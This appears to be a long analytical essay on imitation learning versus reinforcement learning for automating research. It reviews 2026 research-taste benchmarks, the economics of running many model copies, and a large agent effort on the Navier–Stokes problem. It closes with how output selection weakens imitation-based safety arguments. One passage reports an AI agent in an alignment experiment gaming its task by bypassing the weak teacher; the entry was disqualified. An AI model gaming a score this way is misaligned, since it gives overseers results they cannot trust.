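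Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other does almost as well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thought models were like the first, only more so. Companies choose what their models practice in RL, and he suspected that they often base this practice on the tests they want the models to pass. A model could then score very well on those tests and still make elementary mistakes in ordinary work.

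He also described why RL needs so much practice. In the simplest form of RL, a model takes thousands of steps, receives one score at the end, and learns from that score as if it applied to every step. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and if only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, it carries about 0.01 bits on average. A written demonstration contains far more, which helps explain why developers begin with imitation. Patel pointed out that people who learn research from a mentor seem to need neither thousands of graded attempts nor a large collection of examples.

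The results of 2026 count against the most pessimistic reading of Sutskever's claim. Nobody could have trained a model on the proof of VP ≠ VNP beforehand, so what the models had practiced carried over to a problem that experts had failed to solve for 47 years. But his claim was mainly about how much training a model needs to reach a given level, and a model that generalizes inefficiently can still become very strong if its developers can provide enough practice. The claim remains a serious problem for a pure imitator of the best researchers, which would have few examples and no practice.

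### An experiment that would separate the two

A clean test would start with a large base model trained only on human-written text. Developers would train three copies of it further, each with the same amount of compute. One would learn to imitate expert researchers' records of their work on a set of problems. Another would practice on the same problems by RL without seeing the records, and the third would do both. All three would then attempt research problems that people solved only after the training data's cutoff date, with the same token budget and proof checker.

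If the imitator solved as many problems as the RL-trained copies, reward would be unnecessary. If it needed a hundred times as many attempts to do so, reward would mostly save computing power, and a developer who cared enough about safety could use the extra computing power instead. If it still failed on problems that the RL-trained copies solved easily, reward would be supplying something essential. A failure could also mean that the imitator had too few records, so the developers would need to repeat the test with different numbers of records to see whether the gap shrinks.

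Removing all AI-written text and collecting enough expert records would be expensive. AI companies could run a rougher version of the experiment now, since they can keep copies of their models from before RL. Anthropic could fine-tune such a copy on human research logs, give it the 3-SAT problem and a proof checker, and let it write 14 million tokens, then 100 times as many. If the copy solved the problem, that would be strong evidence that imitation can supply most of the ability. Failure would be weaker evidence against it, because the copy might know enough mathematics but be unable to stay on one problem for that long.

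## How do current models compare with experts in research judgment?

In 2026 several groups compared AI models with human experts on research taste, meaning judgment about which problems to pursue, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The models beat the experts in some tests and did little better than guessing in others. Nearly all of these models had learned from reward as well as from imitating people, so the results don't show how much of their judgment comes from imitation.

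### Directing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing experiments from running them. A researcher, either a person or a model, describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports the results, and the researcher decides what to try next. In a sample task, the researcher picks 500 million tokens of web text in nine languages so that a small model trained on them makes the best predictions. The actual test has eight machine learning tasks, and each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one chip.

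Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert attempted one task, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best human attempt on each task became the standard.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one. Suppose each attempt lasts 40 hours. If the model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model ends with a score that the expert reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The multiplier does not reflect any progress a model makes after passing the expert's final score, so they compare the newest models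 with Claude Opus 5 and convert the result.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At face value, this means it needs about 17 hours of experiments to do what took the best expert 40. Its advantage was mainly speed, since its final solutions improved on a simple starting solution by only 14% more than the expert's did. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

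With more thinking time, Claude Opus 5's multiplier rose from 0.58 at its lowest effort setting to 1.29 at its highest. Performance on this test therefore seems to depend heavily on working through the options, a process that finished papers rarely show.

The tasks suit AI because they give quick, reliable scores. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn also made versions without the scoring method or the data for checking progress. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 on these versions, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. No expert attempted them, so it's unclear whether experts' performance would have fallen as much.

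The experts were still better at telling real improvements from noise. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated a run. Neither the experts nor the models were very original. A language model classified 540 of the models' submissions and all of the experts', and labeled none as having a component new to the literature. These tasks seem to reward skillful use of known methods, so they can't show who would do better on a problem that needs a new idea.

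### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment from April in which Anthropic tested models on alignment research. In the experiment, a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The score is the share of the possible improvement over the weak teacher that the strong model achieves. For example, if the weak teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model reaches 75% with that teacher but could reach 80% with perfect teaching, the score is 0.75.

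Two researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, for about $18,000, and scored 0.97. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which they had not worked on. But when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training system, it made no statistically significant difference. Anthropic warns that such agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given. One copy found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified this entry.

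Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger test in August, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. It covered ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, such as deception and flattery. For each behavior, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour and checked its score on public tests. Separately, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas, and produced 30 for seven of the behaviors. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

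The comparison favored the AI, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the AI result is the best of roughly 150 methods for each behavior, compared with about four human ideas. If AI and human ideas were equally good on average and equally varied, the best idea for a given behavior would still come from the AI about 97% of the time, and the AI would win on all seven behaviors about 82% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that making many attempts with feedback works well, but very weak evidence that a typical AI idea was better than a typical human one.

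Another part of the experiment is more informative about judgment. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the AI chose its own direction. The runs that started from human ideas did no better. But the AI had read the relevant literature in both cases and could abandon a human idea after a fair try. Chen and colleagues also say the researchers they sampled may not represent the strongest alignment researchers.

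They also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. This comes closer to a comparison with leading specialists, because the 72% is the result of a whole company's work. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on this audit, while Anthropic's training presumably had many other goals.

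### Choosing between research proposals

Much of alignment research has no score to improve, so researchers have to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this for AI safety experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 23% their predictions differed, for example about how well a technique would work.

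For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was highly confident and had scored one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Most other models, including Claude Opus 5, were close to 50%, although Opus 5 had slightly outdone the best expert attempts in TasteVal. So the two tests disagree partly because they measure different abilities, not just because they include different models.

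Fable 5 did much worse on pairs whose proposals answered the same question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. On those 18 pairs, models tended to choose the proposal that answered the question more directly, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Some of the gap between models and people may therefore come from a habit of following instructions too closely, which developers could probably correct.

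A score of 77% is not the limit of good judgment on this test. If two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If the researchers' mistakes are independent, an agreement rate of 77% would mean that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with each of them about 87% of the time, and a model that agreed 95% of the time would have to share some of their mistakes. If the researchers tend to make the same mistakes, they are right less often, and a perfect judge would agree with them less often.

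*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) used the choices of papers' authors as the standard. Eight models chose between a next step that a machine learning paper's authors had recommended and a plausible step from a similar paper. Each pair was shown in both orders, and the models chose the authors' step both times in 45% to 68% of 80 pairs, where random answers would score 25%. Ten people, who saw the options in only one order, chose the authors' step 61% of the time on some of the same pairs, where guessing would score 50%. On 24 pairs, at least four models consistently preferred the other step, so models seem to share some tastes of their own. Nobody knows whether those steps would have led to worse research.

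### Anticipating what a field will do

Models score lowest on a test that compares their proposals with what whole research communities later chose to work on. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI and computing, and compared the more than 90,000 proposals they wrote with papers from the first eight months of 2026. A language model judged whether a proposal and a paper had the same problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, and rarer kinds of match counted for more.

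The "human level" in this test is how well the 2026 papers match one another. The papers cover only about 12% of one another's ideas, because researchers seldom publish the same idea twice. The models' proposals cover about 2%, which is 18% of the human level. For cited literature, the models reach 26% of the human level.

The models agreed with researchers about problems much more often than about solutions. In one case, a paper and a model's proposal both addressed the delay in loading parts of a large neural network into memory. The paper's solution was to retrain the network to reuse parts that were already loaded, while the model's was to leave the network unchanged and predict which parts it would need next.

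None of the six models tested was among the strongest available. They were Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and K2 Horizon, most of which are small or cheap. The 18% is therefore weak evidence about the best models, although having the models write many more proposals barely helped. The human researchers also had an advantage, because they could respond to work that came out during 2026.

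Matching was a poor guide to quality. Eleven reviewers scored a sample of proposals and papers without knowing which were which. Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas but got the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100, compared with 49.5 for the human papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer ideas and scored 46.9. These ratings are rough because the reviewers saw only 16 proposals from each model.

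The reviewers also rated the presentation of the AI proposals almost as highly as that of the papers, but gave the proposals an average of 50 for chance of success, compared with 71 for the papers. Proposals that matched no paper scored lowest, at 47, which suggests that most of them were weak ideas rather than good ones the field had overlooked.

### Training judgment on journals and citations

Developers can also train models directly for research judgment. Some projects have tried to train models on one researcher's preferences, but Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to imitate the collective judgment of academic journals. They reduced published articles to short pitches containing only the research question and the theory. They gave each pitch one of four grades, based on the standing of the journal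 that had published the article, and trained the models to predict the grade. For management research, they used 4,479 training pitches.

| Who graded 120 new management pitches | Correct grades |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| Eleven leading models without this training, on average | 31.1% |
| 48 journal editors and editorial board members, on average | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of those editors (89 pitches without a tie) | 41.6% |
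| A small model trained by RL to reason before grading | 40.3% |
| The best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

Gong and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model outperformed the expert panel. The task was to guess where an article had been published, which isn't quite the same as judging research. The model and the editors worked from pitches that left out the methods and results, which the journals had also considered. The model was trained on thousands of graded examples, while the editors saw none. Only about three editors voted on each pitch, and the researchers recruited experts only in management.

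The four grades also make the other models look worse than they are. When GPT-4.1 only had to pick which of two pitches came from the better journal, it was right 76% of the time without the training and 84% with it. So it could already judge fairly well which ideas journals prefer, and the training probably taught it where to draw the lines between grades. The models may also have learned from the training which topics each journal tends to publish. Gong and colleagues doubt that the models rely on surface cues, because untrained models perform so badly, but fine-tuning could have taught the trained models such cues.

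Other studies also suggest that models make useful broad judgments without special training. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that finance papers a model scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in one of the top three journals within two years. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) found that models could often tell which papers experts had recommended, especially after fine-tuning, but could not reliably reproduce finer grades.

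Simple fine-tuning beat RL in the management test, which is encouraging for imitation. Gong and colleagues suggest that this kind of judgment is hard to put into words, so reasoning aloud doesn't help. But they tried only one RL design, and Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success with RL in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They collected about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one paper had many more citations. They then trained a model to reason about the titles and abstracts, rewarding it for picking the more cited paper. This raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% that GPT-5.4 reached without the training.

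The improvement held for papers published after the training period and for pairs of papers linked to the same professor, so the judge model was not just recognizing work by famous people. But Tong and colleagues did not compare it with human experts, and a single paper's citations depend heavily on luck. They then used a smaller version of the judge as a reward to train another model to propose ideas. A panel of three language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. This shows that the model learned to propose ideas that other models rate as likely to be influential, but nobody carried out the ideas to see whether the research would succeed.

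### Would the best researchers pass these tests?

TasteVal and the experiments with automated alignment researchers measure results. An outstanding researcher could outscore everyone else on these tests, so they could in principle show whether a model had reached that level. Most of the other tests measure agreement with ten safety researchers, papers' authors, editors or a whole field. Citations are a kind of result, but they measure how other researchers received a paper.

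A great researcher could do badly on a test of agreement. In the early 1980s, Marshall and Warren would have disagreed with most specialists about which stomach ulcer studies were worth funding. In IdeaTaste, a proposal several years ahead of its field would probably match none of the 2026 papers and count as a failure. High agreement can show that a model has reached ordinary professional judgment, which would be useful for screening ideas, but it can't show that the model's judgment is exceptional.

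None of the tests compares models with people chosen for being the best in their field. TasteVal comes closest, but it had an average of only three experts per task. They were a strong group, and Opus 5.5's typical attempt beat the best of them. But the best of three people picked at random is, on average, at the 75th percentile of the group they come from, and someone at that level among working experts may be far below the few people whose judgment would be most worth imitating.

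A better test could use proposals on which a leading researcher had disagreed with most colleagues before anyone knew the results. Models and ordinary experts would judge the same proposals without seeing the results, which would then determine everyone's scores. The test would have to include cases in which the leading researcher was wrong, because otherwise a model could score well by always disagreeing with the majority. AI companies might be able to build such a test from their private archives, which other companies' models have not seen.

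## Can many fast copies of a competent researcher replace an exceptional one?

An imitator that falls short of the best researchers might make up for it in numbers, because developers can run as many copies as their chips allow. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, gave a rough calculation for a system that could do all of an AI company's research. The chips used to train it could run about 40 million forward passes per second, each producing one token. Even if it needed a thousand passes to match one second of a researcher's thinking, the system could do the work of 40,000 researchers working around the clock.

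In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, discussed a similar scenario in which the equivalent of 20,000 top researchers work at 50 times human speed. His median guess was that AI progress would become about 20 times as fast for a few months or years, but he also thought it might barely speed up.

These scenarios assume that the copies are already as good as a company's own researchers. Imitation learning raises the question of whether weaker copies would be enough. In Shockley's model, someone who is 50% better than a competent researcher at all eight steps of research produces about 26 times as many papers, so about 26 competent copies would match that person's number of papers but might never write one as good as that person's best.

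### When more attempts are enough

Suppose a competent researcher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem in one attempt. By the earlier formula for pass@k, at least one of 10,000 independent attempts succeeds about 63% of the time, and at least one of 30,000 succeeds about 95% of the time. A thousand copies, each making one attempt a day, would take a month to make 30,000 attempts.

Now suppose the result needs five insights, and a competent researcher finds each one 1 time in 100. If nobody can tell whether an insight is right until the whole argument is finished, a complete attempt succeeds 1 time in 10 billion (100⁵). The thousand copies would need about 27,000 years to make that many attempts. But if they can check each insight as they find it, they need about 100 tries for each, or 500 in all.

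If a discovery takes five insights, a competent researcher might find each one 1 time in 100, and an exceptional researcher 1 time in 3. When nobody can check partial results, all five insights must be right in the same attempt. The exceptional researcher then succeeds about once in 243 attempts, and it would take about 41 million competent researchers to match that. When each insight can be checked before moving on to the next, the exceptional researcher needs about 15 tries and a competent one about 500, so about 33 competent researchers would be enough. Whether copies can replace talent therefore depends much more on how well people can check partial results than on how many copies they can run.

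The checks also have to be very accurate. If each check accepts every right insight but also 1% of wrong ones, about half of the accepted insights will be wrong, because wrong insights are 99 times as common as right ones before checking. Only about 3% of the finished arguments would then be right at all five steps.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model share its training and therefore its blind spots. Suppose that on 40% of problems, every copy makes the same false assumption and so misses the right answer. The copies can then solve at most 60% of the problems, no matter how many copies there are or how fast they run. To solve the rest, they need a source of different ideas, such as new data, another model or a person who questions the assumption.

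### What repeated sampling has achieved

Experiments with language models fit this arithmetic well. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues gave an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, real programming problems with automatic tests. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250 attempts, more than the 43% that the best systems at the time solved with one attempt.

Extra attempts helped much less when no program could pick out the right answer. On competition mathematics, a small Llama model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of problems with 100 attempts at each, and to 98.4% with 10,000. But choosing an answer by majority vote or with a model trained to grade answers gave the right one for about 40% of problems at 100 attempts, and for only about one percentage point more at 10,000.

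Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied what happens when a check exists but misses some errors. They found that weaker models more often wrote code that passed the basic tests but failed more thorough ones. Beyond a certain point, more attempts couldn't bring a weak model up to the accuracy a strong model achieved on its first try, because the extra attempts also produced more wrong answers that passed the basic tests.

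### How different are a model's ideas?

Repeated attempts help less if they keep producing the same ideas. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues had a language model write 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics, and only about 5% were left after they removed near-duplicates. If only 500 of 10,000 attempts at the earlier problem were different, the chance of success would fall from 63% to about 5%.

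Using several models helps less than one might expect. Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one widely used test, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, which makes it less likely that better copies will catch each other's mistakes.

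The IdeaTaste study by Zhong and colleagues compared AI research proposals with papers that people published in 2026. It also scored each proposal and paper for distinctness, measured as the percentage of its content that didn't appear in any of its closest neighbors. Human papers scored 84% to 88%, while proposals by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 13% to 19% when the model chose its own topics.

Developers can fix much of this lack of variety. In one field, machine learning systems, K2 Horizon's variety score rose from 49% to 85%, the same as the human score, when its copies received different topics and could read one another's proposals. But the share of the human papers' ideas that the copies matched rose only from 0.9% to 1.3%, while human papers matched 13.6% of one another's. Most of the added variety came from ideas that no human researchers had published.

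Zhong and colleagues also tested directly whether more proposals would help. They increased the number from each of two models from 300 to the number of human papers in each field, which was 3.8 to 17 times as many. Matching rose slowly, then leveled off well below the human level. Both models were small and cheap, but the result is what we would expect if some human ideas are very unlikely to occur to a model, however many copies are working.

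### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest known test of whether many copies can replace an exceptional researcher is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for settling whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The official problem lists four statements to prove, of which A and B are that the fluid always stays smooth, and C and D are that it can blow up under a smooth outside force.

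OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on September 1, after hearing rumors that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, the company set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Different groups received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem.

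The agents also tried easier problems. Nearly 100 of them proved in about 50 hours that a fluid without viscosity, which the Euler equations describe, can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Its staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used the coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it.

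The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem. At the earlier estimate of 4 million tokens a year, a researcher narrating their work would take about 32,000 years to produce that many. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that OpenAI put the price for a customer at $15 million.

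The solution, set out in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is a vortex that spirals inward and becomes long and thin. When a time τ remains before the blowup, the volume of its core is proportional to τ^(3/2 − h) and its speed to τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a small positive constant. Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, or

τ^(3/2 − h) × τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h).

As τ approaches zero, the speed becomes infinite but the energy of the core approaches zero. By itself, the vortex would need an outside force that also became infinite, which the rules forbid. The proof therefore adds small, rapidly varying pulses to the flow, which cancel the infinite part of the force and leave a smooth one.

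### Whose method was it?

The rumors concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had been working for about a year on blowup under a smooth force, using models from several companies. On August 15 they obtained such a blowup for the Euler equations, but they had not solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They announced their results earlier than planned, about twelve hours before OpenAI announced its own.

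Their approach came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already produced blowups under non-smooth forces. According to Buckmaster, almost nobody else was following this route, so he became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's result also used a force. Scientific American reports his allegation that OpenAI turned to forcing after learning of the pair's work. Buckmaster had also put all his drafts into Codex. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used them and that he was not accusing anyone.

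OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It first said it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that a day later OpenAI said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. That period includes the August 15 breakthrough but not the earlier months of the collaboration.

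OpenAI also says that the proofs differ significantly, which Buckmaster disputes. Tao (2026) explains that the method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow. The existing flow amplifies each correction until that correction dominates, and then the method adds the next one. In OpenAI's proof, the flow also amplifies small, rapidly varying pulses, but they die away, and the blowup happens in the vortex itself. Quanta Magazine says that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, although OpenAI's paper does not mention them in its account of previous work.

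There is no public evidence that the pair's drafts reached OpenAI's system, and the forced versions were among the four that OpenAI gave its agents anyway. But the rumor clearly helped, because part of an exceptional researcher's skill is knowing which famous problem is ready to be solved, and the rumor gave OpenAI a strong hint about that. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this to computer security, where a rumor that a bug exists can be enough for AI agents to find it.

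The result shows that a huge number of agents can solve a problem that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. It is weaker evidence that many competent researchers can replace an exceptional one, because the agents were more than merely competent and had human help. OpenAI used a model considerably stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and its staff chose the problems, moved the agents and shared ideas between groups. OpenAI has not said whether 100 agents would also have solved Navier–Stokes, given more time.

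Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that in November Buckmaster and Alpöge, making heavy use of AI, proved blowup for Navier–Stokes with no outside force. They had a computer build an approximate solution and then proved that an exact one lies nearby, a strategy that experts had expected might work. Two exceptional people directing AI models got a stronger result than 10,000 agents had, but they had two more months, and nobody has published how much computing they used.

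### What happens when many people work together?

Mathematicians have tried having many people work together on one problem. The first Polymath project, a 2009 collaboration on Timothy Gowers's blog, found the new proof it sought after 27 people had written about 800 comments in 37 days. Small contributions from many people helped, but Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields Medalists, were among the most active participants.

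In a later project, the crowd's work is easier to separate from that of individuals. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. A Polymath project refined his argument and reduced the bound to 4,680. Then James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate, found a different method that reduced it to 600. Tao found the method independently. The project adopted it and reached 246. The crowd was extremely good at improving a number that everyone could check, but both of the ideas it built on came from individuals.

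Another Polymath project worked on Paul Erdős's problem about patterns in sequences of +1 and −1, but stalled in 2012. Tao solved the problem in 2015, using a simplification from the project and a recent advance by two other mathematicians. So a crowd's unfinished work can still help an exceptional researcher.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game against more than 50,000 people, who chose each move by vote. Four young players recommended moves, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, organized much of the analysis. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but he said he had never put so much effort into a game. The crowd played far better than its typical member could have, partly because anyone could test a suggested move on a board or with a chess program. This is only one game, and Krush's role makes it hard to say how much the crowd's size contributed.

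Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) studied team size in more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They measured whether a work replaced earlier work or built on it:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c).

Here a is the number of later works that cite the work but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite its references but not the work. If the three numbers are 6, 2 and 2, D is 0.4. A high D means later researchers treated the work as a new starting point.

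Wu and colleagues found that larger teams had lower disruption scores (D), even among teams that included the same person. Papers by one author were about as likely as papers by five to be among the most cited, but 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive. Critics have pointed out that long reference lists tend to lower D. Large teams may also choose safer projects because they need more funding. The finding suggests that adding people to a project is a poor way to find a new direction, but it may not apply to copies of a model, because they don't need salaries or promotions.

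### When experiments are the bottleneck

More thinking also doesn't make experiments run faster. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times as much thinking in total. They estimated that AI progress would become only about 2 to 20 times as fast, and most named computing power for experiments as the main limit.

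A simple formula gives similar numbers. If experiments take up a share s of a project's time and everything else becomes 900 times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/900).

If the copies can't make experiments run faster, they can speed up research by a factor of at most about 2 when experiments take half the time, and about 20 when they take 5% of it. The copies also need chips. The scenario in the interviews assumed that a company had enough extra chips to run them, but a real company would have to take some from its experiments.

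The copies could get more out of each experiment. Davidson suggests that they could find subtle bugs before a run starts, watch it constantly and stop it once the answer is clear. They could also work on improvements that need little computing, such as better prompts. He considers slow experiments the strongest objection to his scenario, in which software progress becomes ten times as fast, but he doesn't find it decisive. Small experiments would benefit most, because much of the effort they take is people writing code. However, some methods work only at large scale, so small experiments can't always replace large ones.

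Good judgment about which experiments to run is more valuable when experiments are scarce. Suppose a company can run 100 large experiments a year, and that 1% of those chosen by a competent researcher lead to an important result, compared with 10% for an exceptional researcher. The company can then expect one important result a year from the competent researcher's choices and ten from the exceptional researcher's. With a million more copies of the competent researcher, it could still expect only one, unless the copies also chose better experiments. One of the five interviewees thought that a few experiments account for most of the value and that the copies might find more of those. Another thought that many people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. In TasteVal, AI models got more out of a fixed amount of computing than experts did,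 which is some evidence for the more optimistic view, at least on small tasks with clear scores.

### Where numbers can replace talent

Running many copies is most useful in mathematics with computer-checked proofs, in algorithm design, and in engineering problems with a reliable score. Even there, it only works if the model takes the necessary steps at least some of the time, and it helps a lot if someone can recognize partial progress. A proof checker can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it will help prove the theorem. That may be why OpenAI's staff collected the agents' most promising ideas instead of letting all the agents continue.

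In machine learning research, many fast copies of a competent researcher can replace an exceptional one for finding bugs, tuning methods and running many small experiments. They are less useful for deciding which large experiment to run, and in laboratory science, where each test may take weeks.

Many fast copies of a competent researcher are a poor substitute for an exceptional one in conceptual alignment research. If 10,000 copies each wrote an argument that a system was safe, an expert who spent an hour on each would need about five years of full-time work to read them all. If other copies did the reading, they might accept the same mistakes the writers made. In this field, a plan that relies on imitation learning probably needs copies of exceptional people or a much better way to check arguments.

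### Is choosing the best output still imitation?

Choosing among a model's outputs is a borderline case, because the model is still a pure imitator but the system of model and selector is not. How far that system departs from imitation depends on how often someone makes a choice.

If the model produces a certain output with probability p, the chance that the output appears among n samples is at most n × p. Choosing one of 10,000 samples therefore makes any output at most 10,000 times as likely as it is in a single sample. If the model would write a dangerous plan once in a trillion attempts, even a selector that picked such a plan whenever one appeared would do so at most once in 100 million selections. Much of Cohen and Hutter's safety argument would still hold under this kind of selection, as long as the model imitates well enough to make dangerous outputs that rare.

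Choosing at every step weakens that protection. Picking the best of 100 samples five times in a row can make a particular sequence up to 10 billion times as likely. This makes the discovery with five insights practical, but it could also make practical a harmful plan that people would almost never carry out. A long project with thousands of such choices is more like a search for whatever the selector rates highest than like imitation of a researcher.
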